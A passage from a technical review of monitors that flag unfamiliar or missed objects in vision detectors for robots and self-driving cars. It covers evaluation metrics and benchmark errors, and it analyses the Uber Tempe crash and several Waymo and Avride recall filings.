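These counts include every box on an unfamiliar object as an error, so the ideal result is zero, but a detector that achieved this could be dangerous in a car. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the detector on 100 pictures of horses marked as background, and the number of "pedestrian" boxes on other pictures of horses fell from over 1,000 to about 300. A car will still brake for a horse mislabelled as a pedestrian, but after the extra training the detector may not report the horse at all.

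A filter is safer in this respect because it relabels the box as "OOD" but keeps it, so the planner can still steer around the object. Wu and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter took only 0.3 milliseconds per prediction, but on its own it left about half of the false labels uncorrected.

Builders can use the ranked list of errors to decide whether the extra training makes sense. If the forceps-counting robot labels a clamp "forceps", it can overlook a missing pair, so teaching its detector to ignore clamps removes a dangerous error. For a car, the training is defensible only if something else reliably detects obstacles, such as a sensor that doesn't depend on class names. Builders who use the training in a car should measure how many real obstacles the detector stops boxing as well as how many false labels disappear.

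### Asking a second model to confirm each name

Another approach compares the detector with a larger model that knows more kinds of object. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, used SAM3, a model that finds every object matching a text prompt. Their monitor needs no extra training and works in five steps:

1. The detector processes the image and returns boxes with class names, such as one "car" and one "cow".
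2. SAM3 converts the same image into features once.
3. The monitor prompts SAM3 with each class name the detector used, and SAM3 returns its own boxes and scores for "car" and "cow".
4. For each of the detector's boxes, the monitor looks for SAM3 boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.2.
5. If at least one of these SAM3 boxes scores above a threshold, the monitor accepts the detector's box. Otherwise it marks the box as out-of-distribution.

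In their example, SAM3 finds the car in the same place but finds no cow, because the animal is an elephant.

With a detector trained on general photographs, the monitor, set to accept 95% of boxes on known objects, also accepted 6.6% of boxes on unlisted objects from COCO and 16.5% of those from OpenImages. With a detector trained on street scenes, it accepted about 5% from both. These rates are much lower than the familiarity scores' rates, but the comparison is rough because the detectors and samples differ.

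Each test image contained either known or unlisted objects but not both, which makes a loose overlap rule look better than it is. In a mixed scene, SAM3's correct box on a real car could overlap the detector's "car" box on a neighbouring mattress, and the rule would wrongly confirm the mattress as a car. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore ran a second test on scenes that could contain both kinds, where the share of unlisted objects accepted rose to about 16%.

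Many of the alarms counted as false were justified. In the COCO test, 5% of the boxes on images of known objects triggered an alarm. Detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it, accounted for 4.73 of those 5 percentage points. The other 0.27 points were real objects that SAM3 failed to confirm, such as a chair that looked more like an armchair.

The opposite error, accepting an unlisted object, is more worrying because SAM3 can make the same mistake as the detector. The detector labeled a pineapple a potted plant, and SAM3 accepted that label. Small unlisted objects were also accepted more often than large ones (22% versus 4%).

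Most importantly, the monitor only checks names that the detector has already used. The detector drew no box in 37% to 76% of the images of unlisted objects, depending on the training data and test set. SAM3 received no prompt for those images, and the low error rates above exclude them.

The monitor took about 0.1 seconds to check a frame on a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, and the smaller computer in a vehicle would probably take longer. The monitor is better suited to a clinical robot or rover that can pause before acting.

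### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

A detector can also miss people in ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor, KGFP, to predict missed people directly. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on 64,115 COCO photographs of people and labelled each photograph "unsafe" if the detector missed anyone and "safe" otherwise. They used 90% of the photographs for training and the rest to set the threshold.

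KGFP combines the detector's internal features with a summary of the whole image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model that has learned from images without human labels. It turns the two sources into vectors a and b, each with 64 numbers, and compares their directions:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Training pushes the vectors to point the same way for safe images and different ways for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects an image if their similarity is below 0.843, an angle of more than about 33 degrees. Two random vectors of this length are almost certainly much further apart, so meaningless input should trigger an alarm.

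The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images that each monitor accepted. KGFP does not change the detector's boxes, so it can raise this figure only by rejecting images in which the detector missed people.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest-neighbour monitor | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
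| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Average of six changed styles | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour monitor hardly helped, because most of the missed people were in familiar-looking scenes. This is good evidence for training a monitor on the detector's failures, but the advantage of doing so nearly disappeared when the visual style changed. In the images that KGFP accepted, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people, so it still missed about two of every three. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new visual styles as well, but its results contradict that.

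The bad-weather test is more relevant to cars than the cartoon test, which is severe but uses images a car won't encounter. KGFP raised recall by 5.3 points in bad weather, compared with 20.2 points on ordinary photographs.

#### How many images the monitor rejected

A monitor can achieve high recall by rejecting almost everything, so the share of images it rejects matters as much as the recall. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report that share. They give only the threshold, which wrongly rejected 5% of the safe images in the data they used to set it. The share of all images rejected also includes the unsafe images that the monitor correctly rejected.

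The recall figures imply that the rejected images contained at least 24% of all the people in the ordinary photographs. The detector found 64.3% of all the people. Even if everyone it found was in an accepted image, a recall of 84.5% on those images means that they contained at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. The share of images rejected could be smaller than 24%, because crowded images are more likely to include a missed person. A car that had to slow down or stop for that many people might be unusable, so a builder needs the rejection rate on the machine's own route before choosing such a monitor.

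KGFP also covers only people. It gives one alarm for the whole image without showing where the missed person might be. It must run both YOLOv8 and DINO, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this causes.

### Why duplicated objects pass these monitors

Two identical pairs of forceps both look like the forceps in the training data, so both get normal familiarity scores. If the detector reports one pair twice, the extra box looks just as familiar. Each of the four score formulas uses one box at a time, so none accounts for how many boxes there are or how they relate to one another. An "unknown" class and an anomaly map don't help either, because nothing in the scene is unfamiliar.

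SAM3-O2D2 accepts a detector's box if any SAM3 box of the same class overlaps it enough. One SAM3 box can therefore confirm two detector boxes on a single pair of forceps. A wide box around two pedestrians can also pass, since its IoU with SAM3's box for each pedestrian may be well above 0.2. A poster of a person would probably pass because SAM3 receives the same pixels as the detector.

A builder could match each SAM3 box to at most one detector box. An unmatched detector box would then suggest that the detector reported the same object twice, and an unmatched SAM3 box would suggest that it merged or missed a copy. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test this rule, and it would fail whenever both models merge the same neighbouring objects.

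KGFP is a partial exception. In its training, an image is labelled unsafe if the detector merges two people into one box, so KGFP may learn to recognise some crowded scenes where merges are likely. But an image isn't labelled unsafe just because one person has a second box, and Zimmermann and colleagues report no separate results for merged people.

### Checks that can reveal duplicates

To catch these errors, a monitor needs information beyond the appearance of each box. The example checks below follow from simple geometry and counting, and a builder would have to measure how often each one fails on the real machine.

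An *expected count* works when someone knows what should be present. If a tray should hold ten forceps and the robot reports nine, it should stop and ask. A matching total is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel out. Giving every instrument its own slot solves much of this, because the robot can check each slot for exactly one instrument. A car has no list of the pedestrians it will meet, so this check is little use on the road.

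Instead of using the list, a monitor can use *tracking* to compare detections with those from recent frames. Objects normally leave a scene by crossing the edge of the image or passing behind something. If two pedestrians walk towards each other and one box vanishes where they meet, the tracker should keep both pedestrians until there is evidence that one has left. Two boxes that keep the same offset as they move can indicate that one object has been reported twice. Two people walking side by side can produce the same pattern, so a car should respond by requesting another check, not by deleting a box.

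*Depth* can help show whether two overlapping boxes contain two objects or one. If two "person" boxes overlap heavily and the lidar points inside them form two groups, at 12 and 14 metres, there are probably two people. If all the points lie at 8.5 metres, the monitor can estimate real sizes from the boxes. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 200 pixels high at that distance is 1.7 metres tall. A second box that covers only the head and chest, 90 pixels high, would be a person 0.77 metres tall floating almost a metre above the road. That suggests the second box is a duplicate, unless a parked car or a wall hides the lower part of a second person. Depth also helps to reject posters, but not mirror images.

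A *second view* can separate objects that line up in the first one, but only if the cameras are far enough apart. Suppose one pedestrian stands 10 metres from the camera and another stands directly behind, 12 metres from it. In a second camera 1 metre to the side, with the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, their images shift by 1,000/10 = 100 pixels and 1,000/12 = 83 pixels. That separates them by only 17 pixels, so if both boxes are about 100 pixels wide, their IoU is still about 0.7 and NMS may again delete one. A camera looking across the road from 10 metres away would capture the full 2 metres between them, which is about 200 pixels in the image.

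Few cars have a view from another position available when they need it, but a robot arm can move its camera to the other side of the tray, and a rover can drive a short distance and take another picture. Moving the camera also helps distinguish reflections from real objects, because the forceps' reflection in a steel retractor shifts differently from the forceps themselves.

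## Setting the alarm threshold and checking the monitor

Every monitor's alarm needs a threshold. A strict threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but raises more false alarms on ordinary ones. Research papers usually summarise this trade-off with two numbers, AUROC and FPR95, but neither measures how often the machine would stop unnecessarily.

### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

*AUROC* stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known objects that a monitor accepts against the share of unfamiliar objects it accepts, at every possible threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area under the curve equals the probability that the score correctly ranks a random pair of one known and one unfamiliar object, with ties counting as half.

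Suppose a monitor gives four cars familiarity scores of 9, 8, 6 and 4, a mattress 7 and a pushchair 3. The car scores higher in six of the eight possible pairings of a car with one of the other two objects, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones, so lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". "Positive" here usually means "accepted as known", so a false positive is an unfamiliar object that passes without an alarm, not a false alarm.

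Some papers reverse these terms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for machines that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. A builder comparing two suppliers should check which convention each uses.

### Why most alarms are false when unfamiliar objects are rare

Suppose a detector boxes a million objects, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of known objects flags the other 5%, which gives 49,950 false alarms. At an FPR95 of 20%, the monitor misses 20% of the unfamiliar objects and catches the other 800. Only 1.6% of its 50,750 alarms are therefore correct.

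With the opposite convention, an FPR95 of 20% would mean 950 unfamiliar objects caught and 199,800 false alarms. In general:

share of alarms that are right = (u × c) / (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

Here u is the share of objects that are unfamiliar, c is the share of those the monitor catches, and f is the share of known objects it flags. If one object in ten were unfamiliar, 64% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on u, so they would be the same in both cases. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when unfamiliar cases are rare, and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer average precision for this reason. Average precision does depend on u, but it helps only if the test has about the same mix of objects as the machine's surroundings.

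Published tests show the same problem. Lee and colleagues used a detector trained on street scenes to compare 206,339 boxes on images of known objects with 1,312 boxes on unfamiliar OpenImages photographs. Their best score had an FPR95 of 14%, meaning it missed 14% of the unfamiliar boxes at the threshold that accepted 95% of the others. At that threshold, it flagged about 1,130 unfamiliar boxes and about 10,300 of the others, so roughly one alarm in ten was correct.

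Whether this false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the machine does after an alarm. In the example with a million objects, there are 62 false alarms for every unfamiliar object caught. That may be tolerable if a rover only takes a second picture, but not if a car brakes hard. A car that passes 1,200 known objects an hour would have a false alarm every minute. If a robot counts ten instruments on each tray, about 40% of trays would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

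To limit false alarms to one an hour, the car's monitor would have to accept all but one in 1,200 known objects. It would then catch fewer unfamiliar objects than it does at the 95% setting, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many fewer. A builder should therefore first decide what false-alarm rate is acceptable for the machine, then measure the share of unfamiliar objects the monitor catches at that rate.

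Setting a monitor to catch more errors can sharply increase its false-alarm rate. For the best monitor in *TRIM* (2026), which watches 3D object detectors, the false-alarm rate was 23.9% when the monitor caught half of the cases it was meant to flag, 64.2% when it caught 90%, and 75.9% when it caught 95%.

### What combining frames can gain

An object usually stays in view for many frames, so a monitor can wait for repeated evidence. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it flags an object in at least three of five frames. If the result in each frame were independent, the chance of a false alarm on a known object would fall from 5% to:

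10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

By the same calculation, the share of unfamiliar objects caught rises from 80% to 94%. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a car with strange paintwork looks strange in all of them. The third row of the table assumes that half of the false alarms come from known objects that look odd in every frame, that half of the misses come from unfamiliar objects that look ordinary in every frame, and that the remaining errors are independent from frame to frame.

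| Evidence for each alarm | False alarms | Unfamiliar objects caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 49,950 | 800 | 1.6% |
| Three of five frames, independent errors | 1,157 | 942 | 45% |
| Three of five frames, half of the errors persistent | 25,133 | 890 | 3.4% |
| Three of five frames, all errors persistent | 49,950 | 800 | 1.6% |

Measured gains seem closer to the lower rows of the table. In *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4% at a catch rate of 95%. The AUROC hardly changed between two and eight frames. *TRIM* combines frames with a learned model rather than a vote, so it is only loosely comparable to the table, but its results don't support multiplying the error rates of separate frames.

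Waiting for more frames also delays the alarm. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023), which searches recorded drives for obstacles, discards anything tracked for fewer than ten frames to reduce false detections. The delay doesn't matter in a recording, but at 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 4.6 metres in ten frames. Frames from different distances or angles are more useful than consecutive ones.

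### Errors in the standard benchmark

Many published FPR95 figures for object detectors come from one benchmark. It uses detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, a photo collection with 20 labelled classes, or on BDD100K, a collection of street scenes. The unfamiliar objects come from COCO and OpenImages photographs that supposedly contain none of the known classes. The benchmark counts every box on these photographs as unfamiliar and every box on the PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K test images as known.

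Wu and colleagues checked both assumptions with a detector that recognises over 500 classes. Of the 1,852 OpenImages photographs, 104 contained known objects. These objects made up 12.75% of the PASCAL-VOC model's detections in the photographs and 13.77% of the BDD100K model's.

This error changes the score but not the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 boxes in photographs that supposedly contain only unfamiliar objects, but 13 of the boxes are on cars. The monitor correctly accepts 12 of the cars and wrongly accepts 30 of the other 87 objects. The benchmark counts all 42 as errors and reports an FPR95 of 42%, although the true figure is 30/87, or 34%. Wu and colleagues estimate that the mislabelled photographs raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K.

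The opposite error, leaving unfamiliar objects in the calibration data, loosens the threshold. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.69% of the PASCAL-VOC images and 16.52% of the BDD100K images contain an unfamiliar object that nobody labelled, such as a camel. Suppose 40 of 1,000 boxes used for calibration are on such objects. The 95% rule allows 50 alarms, so if the monitor correctly flags all 40, only ten are left for the 960 known objects. The builder then has to loosen the threshold until the monitor accepts about 99% of known objects instead of 95%. As a result, the machine raises fewer false alarms than planned but lets more unfamiliar objects through.

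An estimated 746 of the objects counted in the PASCAL-VOC images, or 5.6%, are unfamiliar. If the detector drew boxes around all of them, even a perfect monitor would not meet the 95% rule.

These counts depend on a learned model, which makes errors, but a check by hand supports the main finding. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found people or parts of people in 106 of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs and dining tables in 142, although both are PASCAL-VOC classes. Lee and colleagues also follow the standard benchmark, so their figures probably include similar errors.

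Known objects with an unusual appearance also loosen the threshold. The monitor rated some oddly shaped or coloured birds as less familiar than most of the truly unfamiliar objects. When Wu and colleagues removed such outliers, the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour monitor fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. They recommend reporting results with and without the outliers. The result with outliers matters more for a safety decision, because a machine on the road still has to handle strangely dressed pedestrians.

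### Objects that the benchmark leaves out

Mislabelled photographs make monitors look worse than they are, but the benchmark also makes them look better because FPR95 only includes objects that the detector drew a box around. Montoya and colleagues found that an ordinary Faster R-CNN drew no boxes at all on 27% to 59% of the unfamiliar photographs, depending on the training data and test set, so those photographs didn't affect the score.

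Their replacement benchmark has 7,767 photographs, which they checked by hand for known classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, they divided the unfamiliar objects into "near" ones that resemble a known class, such as a zebra or a fox, and "far" ones that don't. They call the objects used to test BDD100K detectors "farther", because these photographs look even less like the training data.

Every labelled unfamiliar object then has one of three outcomes: the detector boxes it and the monitor flags it, the detector boxes it but the monitor accepts the wrong name, or no box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table shows results on OpenImages photographs for two combinations of detector and monitor. GEN is a familiarity score calculated from the detector's class outputs. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

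| Detector and monitor | Unfamiliar objects | FPR95 | Flagged | Accepted with a wrong name | No fitting box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Near | 56.2% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 67.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Far | 52.1% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 87.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Farther | 58.9% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | Near | 32.6% | 24.8% | 6.0% | 69.2% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | Far | 29.9% | 12.6% | 2.9% | 84.5% |
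| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | Farther | 1.1% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 85.1% |

The last row has an almost perfect FPR95, but the machine would get no warning about 85% of the unfamiliar objects. Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class were easier to detect but more likely to be mislabeled. A test that uses only similar or only dissimilar objects would therefore hide the misses or the mislabeling, respectively.

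These figures don't estimate how often a car would miss an obstacle, because most of the photographs aren't road scenes and some of their unfamiliar objects have no label. Montoya and colleagues also point out that a lower confidence threshold would give the monitor more boxes to check. The benchmark excludes photographs that contain both known and unfamiliar objects, so it can't be used to find errors that occur when both appear together.

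### Unknowns that people mistook for known classes

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. A recent check of its 50,000 validation images found 2,597 that could not be assigned to any class. The researchers had two people examine each of these images, with a third joining when they disagreed. The researchers kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was originally labelled as an electric ray.

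No combination of image classifier and monitor achieved an FPR95 below 51%. The best result for a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes was 64.4%. Even with only 655 images, the sampling error is less than 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to change the conclusion.

The choice of test images made a much larger difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran one strong classifier on several collections and reported the best of 21 monitoring scores for each. Its FPR95 was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier set that its makers had checked for known classes, and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. A supplier can therefore quote a low FPR95 by testing on easy unknowns. AUROC would be of little help in detecting this, because it was slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on the hardest of the older sets (84.2% against 83.3%), although the FPR95 was 17 points worse.

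The 51% result is a pessimistic estimate for ordinary use, because every image had already misled a person. It also comes from classifiers, which can't miss an object by failing to draw a box around it. But it is good evidence that current monitors handle close look-alikes badly, and a clinical robot may encounter many of them among surgical instruments.

Some of the monitors compare an image with the names of unfamiliar objects as well as known ones, and one experiment suggests that better names for the unfamiliar objects are a partial remedy. With names from a general dictionary, the average FPR95 across eight vision-language models was 74.6%. Asking a GPT model for 20 close relatives of each known class reduced it to 58.6%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 13.8%, and the models could separate most of the images. A hospital with a complete catalogue of its instruments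 could supply many of those names, but nobody could list every object that might fall off a lorry.

### Changed conditions in driving tests

Some tests of driving monitors create OOD images by adding artificial weather or adversarial changes to ordinary road images. Monitors that measure distance in feature space tend to do well in these tests. The results are useful evidence about whether a monitor can recognise bad driving conditions, but they don't show that it would notice an unusual object, such as a mattress, on a clear day.

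*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *semantic shift*, which means new kinds of object, from *covariate shift*, which means changes in style, such as lighting. A builder needs separate results for the two. An alarm about fog concerns the whole image, and the right response may be to slow down until the fog clears. An alarm about an unfamiliar object has to show where in the lane the object is.

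*OpenAD* is a more suitable starting point for unfamiliar objects. It labels uncommon objects with 3D boxes in 2,000 scenarios from five real driving datasets. But it tests detectors rather than monitors, so a builder would have to run the monitor on the scenarios and score its alarms separately.

### A procedure for checking a monitor

A builder can avoid most of these problems with a test on the machine's own recordings:

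1. **Decide what an alarm will do and how many false alarms the machine can tolerate.**

2. **Use separate recordings for calibration and testing.** Splitting one drive by frame would put the same parked cars in both sets, so split by journey, operation or site. After setting a provisional threshold, have a person inspect every calibration box that it flags. Remove the unfamiliar objects and set the threshold again, but keep the strange-looking known ones.

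3. **Include unfamiliar objects that closely resemble known classes.** For a robot that counts forceps, these would include clamps and needle drivers. Report their results separately from those for very different objects. With 100 independent unfamiliar objects, a measured acceptance rate of 20% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

4. **Test scenes that contain both known and unfamiliar objects, and label each object.** The monitor built on SAM3 did noticeably worse once a scene could contain both.

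5. **Count the objects that got no box.** Suppose a test has 300 unfamiliar objects, of which the monitor flags 180 and accepts 40 under a wrong name, while the detector misses 80. A score based only on boxes would report that 40 of 220 objects passed, or 18%. The machine actually had no warning about 120 of 300, or 40%.

6. **Repeat the test in each important condition with the threshold unchanged.** *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes such a check for lidar detectors, comparing near with far objects, rain with dry weather, and one dataset with another. It sorts objects by the distance of the detector's box, because a false detection has no real object whose distance anyone could measure. Missed objects have no box, so their distances must come from the labels.

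7. **Run the complete machine with the monitor on and off, and compare what it does.** Record whether each alarm came early enough, whether the machine responded safely, and how often it stopped without cause. If a car needs 23 metres to stop, an alarm at 15 metres counts as a catch in the monitor's score but does not prevent the collision. A false alarm can also cause harm if the car brakes in front of a lorry, so the comparison should include new dangers that the monitor creates.

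## Judging the evidence from road vehicles

When a self-driving car hits something or drives where it shouldn't, it may have failed to detect an object, misidentified it, or lost track of its movement. It may also have recognised the object correctly and then responded badly. More training images help mainly with missed and misidentified objects, so a builder needs to know which failure occurred.

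An engineer with the car's log can work through four questions:

1. Did any sensor report something at the object's position early enough for the car to act?
2. Was the name correct, and did it stay the same?
3. Did the predicted path match the path the object took?
4. Given that information, did the car choose a safe action?

The first "no" may not be the whole explanation, because one incident can involve several failures. It helps to ask which single repair would have prevented the harm. People outside the company rarely have the log, so they must rely on investigators' reports and company filings.

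### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

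| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
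| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate a direction, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software combined them with a typical goal for the class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. The woman was walking across the road, but until the last two seconds every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

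A stable label might not have helped. At 3.9 seconds the software had kept the label "vehicle" and still predicted the wrong path. The label "pedestrian" would have given it a better chance, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed. But keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes is a more dependable fix, since a series of positions can reveal sideways movement whatever the label. Uber made this change after the crash.

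The car detected her early enough to stop. Its software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed. The car was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected her, and about 52 metres away when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It wasn't designed to brake as hard as possible just to make a collision less severe.

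Volvo's own emergency braking system was switched off whenever Uber's software drove. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it supports keeping a second braking system more than it shows how well Volvo's would have recognised her.

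The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, so recognition was one failure among several. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own result on the case its engineers had studied most closely, so it is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

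### Six Waymo recalls

Waymo has filed several recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software, maps or operating limits. The table summarises six filings from 2024 to 2026.

| Object or scene | Failure that Waymo describes | Events listed | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
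| Pickup truck towed backwards at an angle | Movement wrongly predicted | 2 collisions | 444 |
| Utility pole in an alley | Low "damage score" | 1 collision | 672 |
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | Poor detection or poor response | 16 collisions | 1,212 |
| Stopped school bus | Car drove on after slowing or stopping | 12 police citations | 3,067 |
| Flooded lane | Car slowed but did not stop | 1 entry | 3,791 |
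| Closed freeway construction zone | Closure not recognised, or other hazards given priority | 13 entries | 3,871 |

The software had detected the object in at least four of the six cases, so a detector with higher recall would not have been enough to fix those cases.

The pickup belonged to a known class but was in a rare pose. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), it was being towed partly in the next lane, at a constant angle to the tow truck. One Waymo car hit it, and another hit it several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Because they involved the same pickup, they provide little more evidence than a single encounter would, but they show that cars with the same software can repeat a mistake within minutes.

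Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists several conditions that had to occur together for the pole collision to happen. The pole stood within the road, the map showed no hard edge around it, the perception software gave it a low damage score, and the car was heading for it with nothing else nearby to avoid. Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. If so, the error was in the software's estimate of harm rather than in its identification of the object.

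The collisions with chains and gates are harder to interpret. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, without giving a number for each cause. Someone building a similar car therefore can't tell from the filing whether to improve the sensors or the planner. The last of the 16 collisions occurred on 11 December 2024, when Waymo was partway through installing the new software, and it is unclear which version that car had.

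A software update created the problem with school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, but drove past it while its lights were still flashing because the software classified them as blocking the bus. The millions of miles driven without this behaviour before the update were therefore no evidence about the new version.

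The flooded lane is a similar failure of response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps cars away from places and weather in which faster roads are more likely to flood. The remedy depends on knowing where floods are likely. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo suspended service in six cities in May after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

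Recognition does seem to be part of the problem in construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April without recognising them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones, either because the software didn't recognise the construction zone or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. A detector could box every cone correctly and the software could still miss the closure, because the arrangement of the cones marks it. The 13 entries happened on only three days, so they are far from 13 independent encounters.

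### Whether two of the fixes worked

Waymo finished installing its school-bus update on 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after that date, so in November 2026 the agency opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy is adequate.

This shows that cars kept passing school buses, but not that the update had no effect. The period after the update lasted almost a year, while Waymo dates the first known event caused by the software fault to eight weeks before the update. If encounters with buses were becoming more frequent, there could be more incidents after the update even if each encounter had become safer. A better test would compare the share of stopped buses that the cars passed before and after the update, and report the number of encounters.

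There may also have been more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, but the school district in Austin, Texas, alone had counted 20 by 1 December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Some of the difference may come from incidents outside the dates that Waymo's filing covers, but if other faults caused the same behaviour, repairing this one would not fix them. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

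The construction-zone remedy had a clearer setback. Waymo began installing it in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving the same month. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

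The DMV's statement describes where the cars went rather than what they detected, so it doesn't show whether recognition or planning failed. It does show that the June remedy didn't cover every closure the cars would meet. Held-out tests of such a repair should vary the signs, cone spacings and road layouts.

### Crashes with objects partly in the lane

In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into crashes involving Avride's robotaxis, which Uber offers in Dallas. The crashes involved lane changes, other vehicles ahead, and stationary objects partly blocking the lane. The Dallas Observer reported 16 crashes, all with a person monitoring the car and one with a minor injury, while Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to 21 incidents. Avride said it had already updated its fleet in response (Alvarez, 2026, *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*).

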